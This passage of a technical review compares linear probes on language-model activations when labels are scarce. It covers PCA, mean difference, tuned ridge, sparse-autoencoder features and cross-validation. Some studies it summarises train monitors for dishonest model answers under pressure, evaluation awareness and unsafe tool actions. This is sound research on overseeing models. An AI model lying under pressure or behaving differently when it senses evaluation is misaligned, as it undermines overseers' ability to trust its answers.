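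Njaradi and colleagues worked out how many components to keep when the basis comes from separate, unlabelled data. Their theory covers least-squares regression on normally distributed inputs with one high-variance direction. If the target depends on that direction, the best choice falls into three regimes:

- With little data of either kind, keep nearly all components, because the estimated ones are unreliable.
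- With plentiful unlabelled data and few labels, keep very few.
- With many labels, keep nearly all again.

Between these regimes, the error peaks where the number of components equals the number of labels, much as it does for unpenalized square loss near n = d. A ridge penalty narrows the range of sample sizes in which dropping components helps, so PCA is most useful when the probe would otherwise have little or no penalty.

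A separate basis also has a drawback. When the basis comes from the labelled examples, their coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so dropping one component doesn't change the least-squares weights on the others. With a separate basis, the coordinates are correlated within the labelled sample, so dropping a component shifts some of its signal into the weights on the others and distorts them. In simulations with 500 dimensions, the unlabelled basis did better when the target lay along the high-variance direction and unlabelled examples outnumbered labelled ones. When the target was 45° away from that direction, the labelled basis did better at most sample sizes, and the unlabelled basis did better only when unlabelled examples far outnumbered labelled ones.

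Njaradi and colleagues compared the two bases on Pythia-70M, a language model with 512-dimensional activations, using SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained probes on 100 to 67,349 sentences. One basis came from those sentences and the other from up to 102,400 passages of the Pile, the text collection used to train the model. They tried up to 14 different numbers of components between 2 and 512, repeated every run with six random seeds, and measured accuracy on 872 validation sentences.

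PCA's advantage over the full space was largest with small and intermediate training sets. At 2,000 labels, an intermediate number of components worked best for models late in training, while little or no reduction was best with the full dataset. The two bases gave similar accuracy except with the smallest training sets, where Njaradi and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between Pile passages and review sentences. The theory implies keeping very few components when labels are scarce, but this failed at 100 labels, the size closest to a few-shot problem. There, the best number of components was high again on average, though it varied between runs. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that sentiment is only weakly aligned with the Pile's main directions.

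The reported advantage of PCA also comes partly from how the number of components was chosen. The accuracy reported for each run is the highest validation accuracy across all the numbers of components tried. For the Pile basis, the options included all 512 components, so PCA could never score below the full space. The probes had only a weak penalty plus early stopping, and the comparison did not include a tuned ridge probe.

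The best number of components varied by task. In a wider test on nine language tasks, the average best number for the same model with a labelled basis ranged from 8 to 364. Some of the low values may reflect probes that learned little, because the study broke ties in favour of fewer components. Replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones lowered the average best number across tasks from 185 to 99.

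### Noisy labels and a missing baseline

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, ran the comparison with a tuned ridge probe, though on image networks. They took 512- or 1,280-dimensional features from three networks trained on ImageNet and trained probes on them to sort 5,000 images into ten categories. They replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with wrong ones and tested on correctly labelled images.

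Dropping components looked very effective at first. For EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 49% in the full space to 85% with about 60 components. Across the networks, random projections to the same numbers of dimensions gave 40% to 75% of PCA's gain, so much of the benefit came from having fewer weights and the rest from PCA's choice of directions. The first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the separation between class means. With correct labels, dropping components raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

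These full-space probes used scikit-learn's default C = 1, which for 5,000 examples means λ = 0.0002, almost no penalty. Wang and Zhang then held out 1,000 correctly labelled images from the training set to choose the settings. The table gives test accuracy when 40% of the remaining 4,000 labels were wrong.

| Network | Full space, C = 1 | PCA, C = 1 | PCA, tuned C | Full space, tuned C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
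| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The tuned full-space probe beat PCA with a tuned C by 0.6 to 2.7 points, both here and when 20% of the labels were wrong. Wang and Zhang therefore present the PCA sweep as a way to diagnose overfitting and recommend ordinary ridge tuning in practice.

The labels in this experiment were noisy but not scarce, and few researchers with 20 training labels have 1,000 clean ones for validation. Still, the experiment shows how a weak baseline can make PCA look necessary. If a study finds a benefit from PCA without tuning the penalty in the full space, the result may only show that the probe needed some form of regularization.

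### Selecting features by their mean difference

PCA can miss a concept because it doesn't use the labels. Label-guided selection does, but it needs coordinates that are individually meaningful. Raw activation coordinates usually aren't, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, learned from unlabelled text. For each feature, the researcher computes

|average over positives − average over negatives|

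and keeps the features with the largest values. A logistic probe on the kept features then sets their weights. Choosing the features is itself a way of fitting the labels, and it can overfit. Suppose a feature is active on a fifth of all texts regardless of the concept. With three examples per class, the chance that it is active on every example of one class and none of the other is 0.8%. Among 1,000 such features, about eight would look like perfect detectors.

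Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this method on 113 two-class datasets, on subjects from news headlines to grammar and computer code. Most experiments used the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The team kept the top 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million, and fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The five baselines, all trained on the raw activations, were ridge logistic regression, PCA followed by unpenalized logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

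They tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes would help a researcher who already had the baselines. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC, using rules that varied with training size, and recorded its test AUROC. They did this with and without the sparse-autoencoder probes among the options, at 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024.

Adding the new probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any size. They also didn't help on average when classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and Kantamneni and colleagues found the same on Llama-3.1-8B. With up to 1,024 balanced examples, the procedure selected a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

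At the smallest sizes, many methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to the sparse-autoencoder probes, so the procedure often chose those probes without evidence that they were better. A tie-breaking rule that favoured ridge might have produced a different average. The test pooled its five baselines, which did not include the mean difference, so it doesn't rank PCA against ridge at small n. When labels were plentiful, ridge logistic regression most often had the best test AUROC.

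Selection works very well when one feature happens to match the concept. A single feature for living rooms and parlours identified texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC above 0.99. But selection can also pick a feature that tracks an accident of the dataset. The best single feature for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, with an AUROC of 0.82, responded mainly to punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Logistic regression on raw activations relied on the same clue.

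Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion at OpenAI. Their selected features beat a ridge probe on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong factual answers. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Tillman and Mossing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B | ChatGPT-4o |
| Tasks | 113 | 4 |
| Tokens read by the feature probe | Last token | All tokens |
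| Features kept | 16 or 128 | 1,000 |
| Features in the dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 512,000 |
| Baseline without an autoencoder | Best of five methods | Ridge probe on the last token |

The choice of tokens probably matters most. Tillman and Mossing used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, so one threatening sentence in a long conversation can still affect the result. The ridge probe used only the information that had reached the last token. Max-pooling raw activations made their probe worse, plausibly because a large value in one raw coordinate has no particular meaning.

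The fourth task, film-review sentiment, supports this explanation. With few labels, the max-pooled features did worse than the ridge probe. A version of the autoencoder probe that read only the last token did about as well as ridge, so Tillman and Mossing attribute the worse result to the pooling. They suggest that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment and the other tokens mainly add noise.

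Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooling on 60 of their datasets. Sparse-autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. With max-pooling, they beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the baseline access to all tokens too, using a probe that learns one direction to score tokens and another to weight them. When each method could use either its last-token or its pooled version, the sparse-autoencoder probes won 8.7% of the time.

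Over half of the apparent advantage therefore disappeared once the baseline used the whole text. The OpenAI comparison had no such baseline, so it can't separate the benefit of selecting features from the benefit of using more tokens.

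## How many labels a probe needs to match or beat the mean difference

A direct test would compare the mean difference, a tuned ridge probe and a shrunken-covariance probe on a chat model's activations. Each would be trained on the same two-class sets of, say, 4, 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples, then scored on held-out examples from the same source. No published study appears to have done this. Some experiments use few labels but many classes, and some compare two-class probes at a single training size. Others measure how trained probes improve with more examples but leave out the mean difference, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in their benchmark of 113 datasets.

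### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim worked with the fewest labels. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to detect spam, and on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to answer falsely. For each number of positives, they trained once with an equal number of negatives and once with a large fixed pool of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated this with 10 random seeds and tested on balanced sets.

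The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall here is the share of positives a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

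For the mean difference, extra negatives can at most double the effective number of balanced examples, n_eff, according to its formula. With p examples in each class, n_eff is 2p, and it approaches 4p as negatives are added without limit. At 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 still raises n_eff from 200 to 378. The gain in AUROC probably disappears there because the probes are already close to their ceiling.

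Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails from 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many positives made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were very similar. Nineteen variations on one email cover little of the range of real spam, and they shift the class mean towards the generator's style.

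These averages combine several kinds of probe, so they don't rank the mean difference against a trained one. The nearest relative of Δμ in the study is a centroid probe with the score

cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋) = (h/‖h‖) · (μ₊/‖μ₊‖ − μ₋/‖μ₋‖)

If the two means have the same length, the last bracket is Δμ divided by that length. The probe then differs from the mean difference only in dividing each activation by its own length. If the means differ in length, the probe discards that difference, which Δμ would use. The centroid probe got much worse as the share of synthetic text grew, while the benefit to linear probes only tapered off.

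The linear probe in the main runs used a fixed C of 1, which is a very weak penalty at this width. Even if the centroid probe clearly outperformed it, that would not show that the centroid probe is better than a well-regularized linear probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim list the mean difference and LDA as probes to test in future work.

### Two to ten examples per class

Qu's experiment is the closest substitute for the missing one because Qu varied the number of labels and tuned the trained probe. The inputs were embeddings, vectors that a model produces to represent a whole text, usually for search or comparison. The four datasets were Banking77 (77 kinds of banking request), CLINC150 (150 kinds of general request), TREC (six types of question) and AG News (four news topics).

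Two of the three embedding models, MiniLM (384 dimensions) and BGE-large (1,024), are bidirectional encoders, in which each token's representation can depend on the text before and after it. The third, E5-Mistral (4,096), is built from a decoder, in which each token's representation depends only on that token and the text before it.

With k at 2, 3, 5 and 10 examples per class, this gave 48 settings. For each, Qu drew 10 random training sets and tested on the dataset's full test split. Qu chose the logistic probe's C by cross-validation within the training set, so tuning used no extra labels. An earlier run with C = 1 had scored 3 to 4 points lower in every setting, enough to change several of the comparisons. Accuracy at k = 5 with MiniLM was as follows.

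| Method | Banking77, 385 labels | CLINC150, 750 labels | TREC, 30 labels | AG News, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic probe | 79.7% | 87.1% | 47.2% | 71.6% |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 86.5% | 52.6% | 71.5% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 86.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The tuned probe led on the datasets with hundreds of labels. With only 20 or 30 labels, nearest centroid tied it on AG News and beat it by 5.4 points on TREC. Qu's counts of wins imply that nearest centroid beat the tuned probe in all eight TREC settings with the bidirectional encoders, where the training sets had 12 to 60 labels, so the TREC result was not due to chance. AG News shows no such gap at k = 5, so a small training set alone doesn't explain the TREC result.

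With the right penalty, the logistic probe should come close to nearest centroid, so cross-validation on 30 labels may have chosen a poor C. The two methods also set their thresholds differently, which affects accuracy when there are several classes.

The ranking changes with the embedding model. Here is Banking77 at k = 5:

| Method | MiniLM, d = 384 | BGE-large, d = 1,024 | E5-Mistral, d = 4,096 | E5-Mistral reduced to 1,024 by PCA |
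|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic probe | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat both the tuned probe and nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 and 7.1 points respectively. On BGE-large, shrinkage LDA lost to nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by about 1.5 points on average. Across the two bidirectional encoders, it matched or beat the tuned probe in only 10 of 32 settings, eight of them on TREC.

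Qu noticed this pattern after seeing the first results, so he or she fixed the criteria for the follow-up tests in advance. One test reduced E5-Mistral's embeddings to BGE-large's 1,024 dimensions. This raised nearest centroid by 3.1 points on Banking77 at k = 5 but left it 12 points behind LDA. In all eight comparisons at equal width, LDA still gained more over nearest centroid on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large, so the number of dimensions can't explain the effect. Qu tentatively suggests that plain distances work badly in E5-Mistral's space and that whitening corrects much of the problem, but the study did not measure the geometry.

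Extra labels reduce LDA's advantage over the tuned probe. On Banking77, LDA's margin on E5-Mistral exceeds its margin on BGE-large by 10.0 points at k = 2, 7.3 at k = 5, 4.0 at k = 10 and 1.5 at k = 30. A likely reason is that a logistic probe with more examples can learn which directions to discount.

### How 77 classes help estimate one covariance

With L classes and k examples in each, the within-class deviations that shrinkage LDA pools span up to L(k − 1) dimensions. At k = 5, that is up to 308 dimensions for Banking77, which has 77 classes, but only 8 for a two-class probe.

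The last column of the next table gives the share of a single direction's squared length that the sample recovers, calculated with the formula that Njaradi and colleagues use for PCA. The data has 4,096 dimensions, and this direction has 101 times the variance of the others.

| Training set at k = 5 | Labels | Dimensions of within-class deviation | Share of the direction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
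| CLINC150 | 750 | 600 | 94% |
| Banking77 | 385 | 308 | 88% |
| TREC | 30 | 24 | 36% |
| AG News | 20 | 16 | 27% |
| Two-class probe | 10 | 8 | 16% |

A two-class probe would need 310 examples, 155 per class, to match Banking77's 308 dimensions. With five examples per class, Banking77 gives poor estimates of the class means but a fairly good estimate of the covariance, which uses all 385 examples. A developer with ten labelled conversations would estimate both poorly, unless they can estimate the covariance from unlabelled text or a large pool of negatives.

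AG News and TREC are therefore better guides to two-class probes than the datasets with many classes. On these two datasets, LDA did worse than nearest centroid in 15 of the 16 settings with the bidirectional encoders. With E5-Mistral, LDA beat nearest centroid in all eight settings, including AG News at k = 2, where eight labels give only four dimensions of deviation. The average lead of 7.1 points is across all four datasets, so the lead in that case may be much smaller.

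Qu compared three embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together, as nearest centroid needs. Monitored chat models are not trained this way, so nearest centroid might do worse on their residual-stream activations. The low AUROC that Sadeghi and Becker measured for the mean difference in three chat models fits this, but only one of Qu's three models, E5-Mistral, is a decoder. Qu also examined residual-stream activations from a generative model and confirmed that the truncated methods break down there too, but did not compare accuracy.

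### Learning curves from 10 to 900 labels

Several recent studies measure a trained probe's performance over the range of label counts where it might overtake Δμ. They show how quickly the probe improves, but not how many labels it needs to overtake Δμ.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models. The models' prompts described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation. The probes read layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and detected high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Each probe scored every token with one learned direction and took a weighted average of the scores. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models that wrote the conversations.

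| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty fitted a curve to each series of scores and estimated how many examples a probe needed for half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. The instruction-following evaluation covered six kinds of failure, including needless refusals and answers that repeat an earlier reply. Probes trained only on the kind of conversation they were tested on needed 7 to 11 synthetic examples for half the improvement, for every concept. Training on one kind of high-stakes situation helped with the other kinds almost as much as training on those kinds directly, but training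 on one kind of instruction failure helped much less with the others.

No single number of labels is enough to make a trained probe worthwhile in every case, because the result also depends on which kinds of example the training set contains. The mean difference would depend on this too, since it is an average over those examples.

These scores come from evaluation conversations that differ from the synthetic training text, so they reflect both the small number of labels and the change in data. Checkervarty repeated the experiment with real training examples from the same sources as the evaluation sets. At 80 examples, AUROC was below its value at the largest training size by 0.02 for harmful replies, 0.06 for high-stakes situations and 0.18 for instruction following. The order of difficulty changed slightly, but instruction following still needed by far the most data.

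The label counts also exclude the separate labelled set used for early stopping. That set had 290 to 1,908 conversations, depending on the concept, so a probe in the row for 10 conversations also relied on at least 290 others.

Few labels are enough when the concept dominates the activations. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced each layer of Llama-3-8B to 100 principal components and trained ridge logistic probes on them. The probes came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 examples. If the PCA uses only the probe's own training examples, reducing to 100 components discards nothing at these sample sizes.

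On Wikipedia text, the first two principal components separated human and machine writing from layer 6 onwards. The two classes therefore differed along the directions of greatest variance, where the mean difference should also do well with very few labels. That a trained probe learns quickly here isn't evidence against the mean difference.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900 for logistic probes on six Qwen and Llama models. Its penalty sweep gives a rare hint about how probes perform under strong ridge penalties. AUROC stayed nearly level as C fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which was close to the best value for every model, and dropped modestly at 0.00001.

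With 900 examples, C = 0.0001 means λ = 11 and C = 0.00001 means λ = 111. Stronger penalties turn the probe towards Δμ, so the drop at the strongest penalty suggests that the mean difference would have been slightly worse than a tuned probe. This evidence is indirect, because the probe could still be some way from Δμ at that setting if the activations have a large enough scale.

Researchers could locate the crossover between Δμ and a tuned probe by fitting a learning curve to each. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) models probe error from 32 to a million labels. One strategy it compares is to fit a power law with an error floor to a probe's results so far and collect more labels only if the curve can reach the target error. Fitting this kind of curve to both methods would also show whether one has a lower floor.

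### Direct comparisons with 144 labels or more

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the mean difference with a logistic probe on 500 concepts, far more than other studies. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 for evaluation. The evaluation included difficult negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The team tuned each method separately. Mean AUROC was:

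| Model and layer | Mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Average | 0.942 | 0.940 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Within Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference led by 0.022 at one layer and trailed by 0.021 at the other, so testing either layer alone could have made one method look better.

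The concepts may have been too easy to detect to reveal a difference between the methods. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts, while the model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so the classes also differed in authorship. Both methods also used every token as a training vector, so the probe had many more than 144 vectors to learn from, though they were not all independent examples.

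Wu and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 6 to 144, on ten concepts with three random seeds, but only for their own method, which learns to detect and steer at the same time. Repeating that sweep for the mean difference and the logistic probe would supply much of the missing evidence.

With more labels, the trained probe beats the mean difference in some studies. von Rütte and colleagues trained on 384 replies per concept and found logistic regression with a ridge penalty clearly more accurate than the mean difference. Its accuracy at detecting whether a reply was appropriate reached about 90% in the late layers of Llama 2 Chat and 85% in Mistral's instruction-tuned model. They first scaled each activation to length 1, then fitted the mean difference's threshold by logistic regression, so a badly placed threshold probably doesn't explain the gap.

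A badly placed threshold is a possible explanation for another result in favour of logistic regression. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, measured 82.3% accuracy for logistic regression and 77.1% for the mean difference on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Their probes classified an activation as true when its score was above zero, with no fitted threshold. The midpoint between the class means has the score

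Δμ · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2 = (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)/2

which is zero only if the two means are equally long. Logistic regression can turn its direction to make a boundary through the origin work, but the mean difference can't. Some or all of the 5.2-point gap could therefore come from the threshold, and an AUROC comparison would have removed that uncertainty.

Averages can also hide large differences on hard concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found that LDA's median lead over the mean difference was only 0.008 AUROC with 400 training examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. The lead was 0.002 in easy cases, where there was little room to improve, and 0.117 in hard ones. Logistic regression performed similarly to LDA.

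Two methods will therefore tend to tie on easy concepts even if one is much better where detection is difficult. Sadeghi and Becker found a similarly large advantage for a corrected probe with 1,000 or more labels, but neither study measured the gap with only tens of labels.

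## Choosing the penalty when there are no labels to spare

A ridge probe can in principle match the mean difference, but only if λ is well chosen. Setting aside labelled examples to tune λ leaves fewer for estimating the direction.

Skipping the tuning also hurts performance. Leaving C at its default of 1 lowered the score of Qu's few-shot probe by 3 to 4 points. Gao and colleagues found a similar drop with plentiful labels in a revised version of their RAPTOR study. The revision adds two baselines, a logistic probe with C fixed at 1 and the mean difference with its threshold midway between the class means. Its table averages results over six models, six datasets and five random splits, with 64% of each dataset used for training.

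| Probe | Accuracy at the layer chosen on validation data | Accuracy averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, tuned | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Ridge, C = 1 | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Mean difference | 82.7% | 74.7% |

At the chosen layer, the tuned probe beat Δμ by 4.0 points and the untuned one beat it by 0.9. On the common-knowledge dataset, the untuned probe did worse than Δμ in all six models, and tuning reversed the result in every one. A comparison that leaves C at 1 can therefore rank the worse method first.

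The mean difference has no penalty to tune, but the researcher still has to pick a layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed mean-difference probes at all 80 layers of a model from each of six training datasets, 480 probes in all, and used AUROC on a labelled benchmark to pick the best one for each dataset. If a benchmark had only 20 examples per class, the AUROC of a useless probe would have a standard error of about 0.09 around its true value of 0.5. If all 80 layers were useless and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.72. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the best score would be lower in practice.

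### How noisy a small validation set is

Accuracy measured on m validation examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m), where a is the true accuracy. With eight examples and a true accuracy of 90%, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/8) = 0.106, or about 11 percentage points. Most differences between methods are smaller than this. If one probe has a true accuracy of 90%, another has 85%, and their errors are independent, then on eight examples the better probe scores higher only 46% of the time, ties 30% of the time, and scores lower 24% of the time.

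Testing both probes on the same examples helps because only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose only the first probe is right on 5% of texts and only the second is right on 2%, so the true gap in accuracy is 3 points. The standard error of the measured gap is about 9 points with eight examples and 4 points with 40. The true gap would be twice the standard error with about 300 examples.

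When the behaviour is rare, the number of positives limits how precisely validation can measure a probe's accuracy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, used up to 2,560 validation responses to choose a layer for each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. For one model, Qwen, only two of the responses were unsafe actions, both from the same family of scenarios, and misclassifying either one lowers balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

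### Cross-validation inside the training set

Cross-validation lets the researcher choose the penalty without a separate validation set. The researcher divides the training examples into folds, trains a probe on all but one fold, scores it on the held-out fold, and repeats this for each fold. The researcher then trains the final probe on all the labeled examples. With tens of examples, the extra computation is trivial.

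Kantamneni and colleagues chose the setting with the highest validation AUROC, using a scheme that depended on n:

| Training examples, n | Data used to choose the setting |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | The training set itself |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out: every pair of examples in turn |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | A single split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

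For ridge logistic regression they tried ten values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵.

With three examples or fewer, nearly every C gives a training AUROC of 1, so the training score is almost no help in choosing the penalty, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The scheme also loses precision just above 128 examples. At n = 128, every example is used once for validation, but at n = 129 only about 26 are, so the standard error at 90% accuracy rises from 2.7 points to 5.9. A researcher with 150 labels would do better to keep cross-validating.

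Small folds produce many ties in accuracy between penalties, so the tie-breaking rule matters at larger n too. The revised RAPTOR starts its search at the strongest penalty and moves to a weaker one only if accuracy strictly improves. This rule is sensible when labels are few because it avoids weakening the penalty without evidence.

Log loss is a poor measure for choosing the penalty if the goal is to rank examples. A strongly penalized probe has weights so small that all its predicted probabilities are close to one half. Its log loss stays near 0.69 even if it ranks every example correctly, so choosing by log loss would favour weaker penalties. Squared error has the same problem, but AUROC does not.

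Cross-validation also fails when the labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped training labels at random, which also corrupted the validation labels, so they stopped selecting methods by validation score and compared two fixed ones.

### Leave-one-out in closed form

Leaving out one example at a time keeps the most data for training, and for ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1 a single fit gives all n results. Let K be the matrix of dot products between the centred activations, and let **1** be a column of ones. If the loss is half the squared error, the fitted values are ŷ = Sy, with

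S = **11**ᵀ/n + K(K + nλI)⁻¹

The error on example i when training excludes it is then exactly

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

The denominator corrects for the example's influence on its own prediction. One decomposition of K is enough to test every λ. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used scikit-learn's version of this method to choose among 29 penalties from 10⁻² to 10⁵ for probes that predict numerical properties such as place and time from transformer activations.

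Leave-one-out cross-validation has a bias that is particularly harmful here. Holding out an example leaves slightly fewer examples of its class in the training set, which shifts its predicted score toward the other class. With 20 examples per class, a probe with an extremely strong penalty gives every held-out positive a score of about log(19/20) = −0.05 and every held-out negative about +0.05. The AUROC over all 40 scores is then zero, even if the probe's direction is excellent.

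*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured this bias on random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ridge logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out. The bias is worse for stronger penalties, so researchers who use leave-one-out to choose a penalty will tend to choose a weaker one.

They correct for this by also removing a random example of the opposite class from each training set. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of ridge logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. When the classes are balanced, holding out one positive and one negative together also removes the bias.

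Ridge regression also has a shortcut for leaving out pairs, in which the 2-by-2 block of I − S for the two examples replaces 1 − Sᵢᵢ. With 20 examples per class, there are 400 pairs of one positive and one negative example, and the share in which the positive scores higher estimates AUROC. The standard error is still about 0.05 at a true AUROC of 0.9, because the 400 pairs come from only 40 examples.

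### Setting the penalty from the training data alone

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage needs no validation labels, although the amount of shrinkage it picks is not always the best one for classification.

Bayesian evidence also holds out no labels, but it uses them to score each penalty. A ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(nλ), which is scikit-learn's C. The evidence for a given C is the probability that this prior assigns to the training labels, averaged over all possible weights:

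p(y | C) = ∫ p(y | w) p(w | C) dw

If C is tiny, the prior gives every label a probability of one half, so the evidence is 2⁻ⁿ. If C is very large, most weight vectors drawn from the prior make confident predictions, many of them wrong. The evidence equals the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. It is therefore higher under a penalty that lets earlier labels predict later ones well, which is similar to what cross-validation measures.

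Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, brought this method to probing. On 28 language tasks, they used the evidence to choose both the type of probe and its penalty. When they weakened the penalty on a linear probe that identified the parts of speech of German words from BERT activations, the gap between training and test loss widened and the evidence fell, so the overfitting could be detected from the evidence without test data. When they gave every weight its own penalty, the best setting pushed many weights to zero.

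They used standard datasets rather than few-shot samples, and the evidence can fail when labels are very few. With one positive example at activation h, one negative at −h and no threshold, the evidence rises steadily from 1/4 to 1/2 as C goes from zero to infinity, so it is highest with no penalty. If the activations of n training examples are all exactly perpendicular, the evidence is 2⁻ⁿ for every C and can't guide the choice. Activations from a small sample in thousands of dimensions can come close to this after centring.

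Later work on activation probes seems to have rarely used evidence-based selection. Qu and Kantamneni and colleagues used cross-validation, and Gao and colleagues used a validation set.

### A fixed default, scaled to the activations

Fixing the penalty in advance leaves every label for training, and Tyagi and Heimersheim did this in their main runs. In separate runs, they tuned C between 10⁻³ and 10⁴ on a pool of labelled examples that they did not count towards the number of positives. Those results therefore don't show what a developer could achieve with only the stated number of labels.

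A default penalty copied from another project may be far too strong or too weak. In the Llama and Gemma models in Sadeghi and Becker, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 for Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 for Gemma. With C = 0.001 and 4,096 dimensions, the strong-penalty formula gives training scores of about 0.02 for a variance of 0.01, so the probe is close to Δμ. For a variance of 5,000, it gives scores of about 10,000, which is far outside the range where the formula holds, and the probe is close to the max-margin direction. For the penalty to be as weak at a variance of 0.01 as it is at 5,000, C would have to be 500.

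The simplest solution is to divide all the centred activations by a single number so that their average squared length is 1. Unlike standardizing each coordinate, this does not change the direction of Δμ. A given C then has a similar effect in every model. At C = 1 or below, the probe is usually near the mean difference, and at C = 1,000 it has moved far towards the max-margin direction.

Rescaling also makes published defaults easier to compare. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* used C = 0.0001, which is equivalent to a C between 6 and 66 on the rescaled activations, because its probes read the standardized activations of all layers at once, between 59,392 and 663,552 numbers. The penalty is therefore weaker than 0.0001 suggests. The scikit-learn default of C = 1, applied to one standardized layer with 4,096 dimensions, is equivalent to 4,096. The study's setting worked well with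 900 training examples, but nobody appears to have established a good default for 20 or 40.

### Keeping held-out examples out of every step

Cross-validation is misleading if the held-out examples have influenced any earlier step. If a researcher computes Δμ from all 100 randomly labelled points in the first section's example and then cross-validates only the threshold, the accuracy will be close to 100%. Using all the labels to choose a layer or a set of features causes a milder version of the same error.

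Standardization and PCA don't use labels, but when there are so few examples, each example noticeably shifts the means and components, so both steps should also be fitted on the training folds only. *World Properties without World Models* does this for its directions, denoising components and standardization. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak in their study from using test AUROC to choose the sparse autoencoders and the number of features to keep. They relied on trends across many datasets, which limits the leak's effect.

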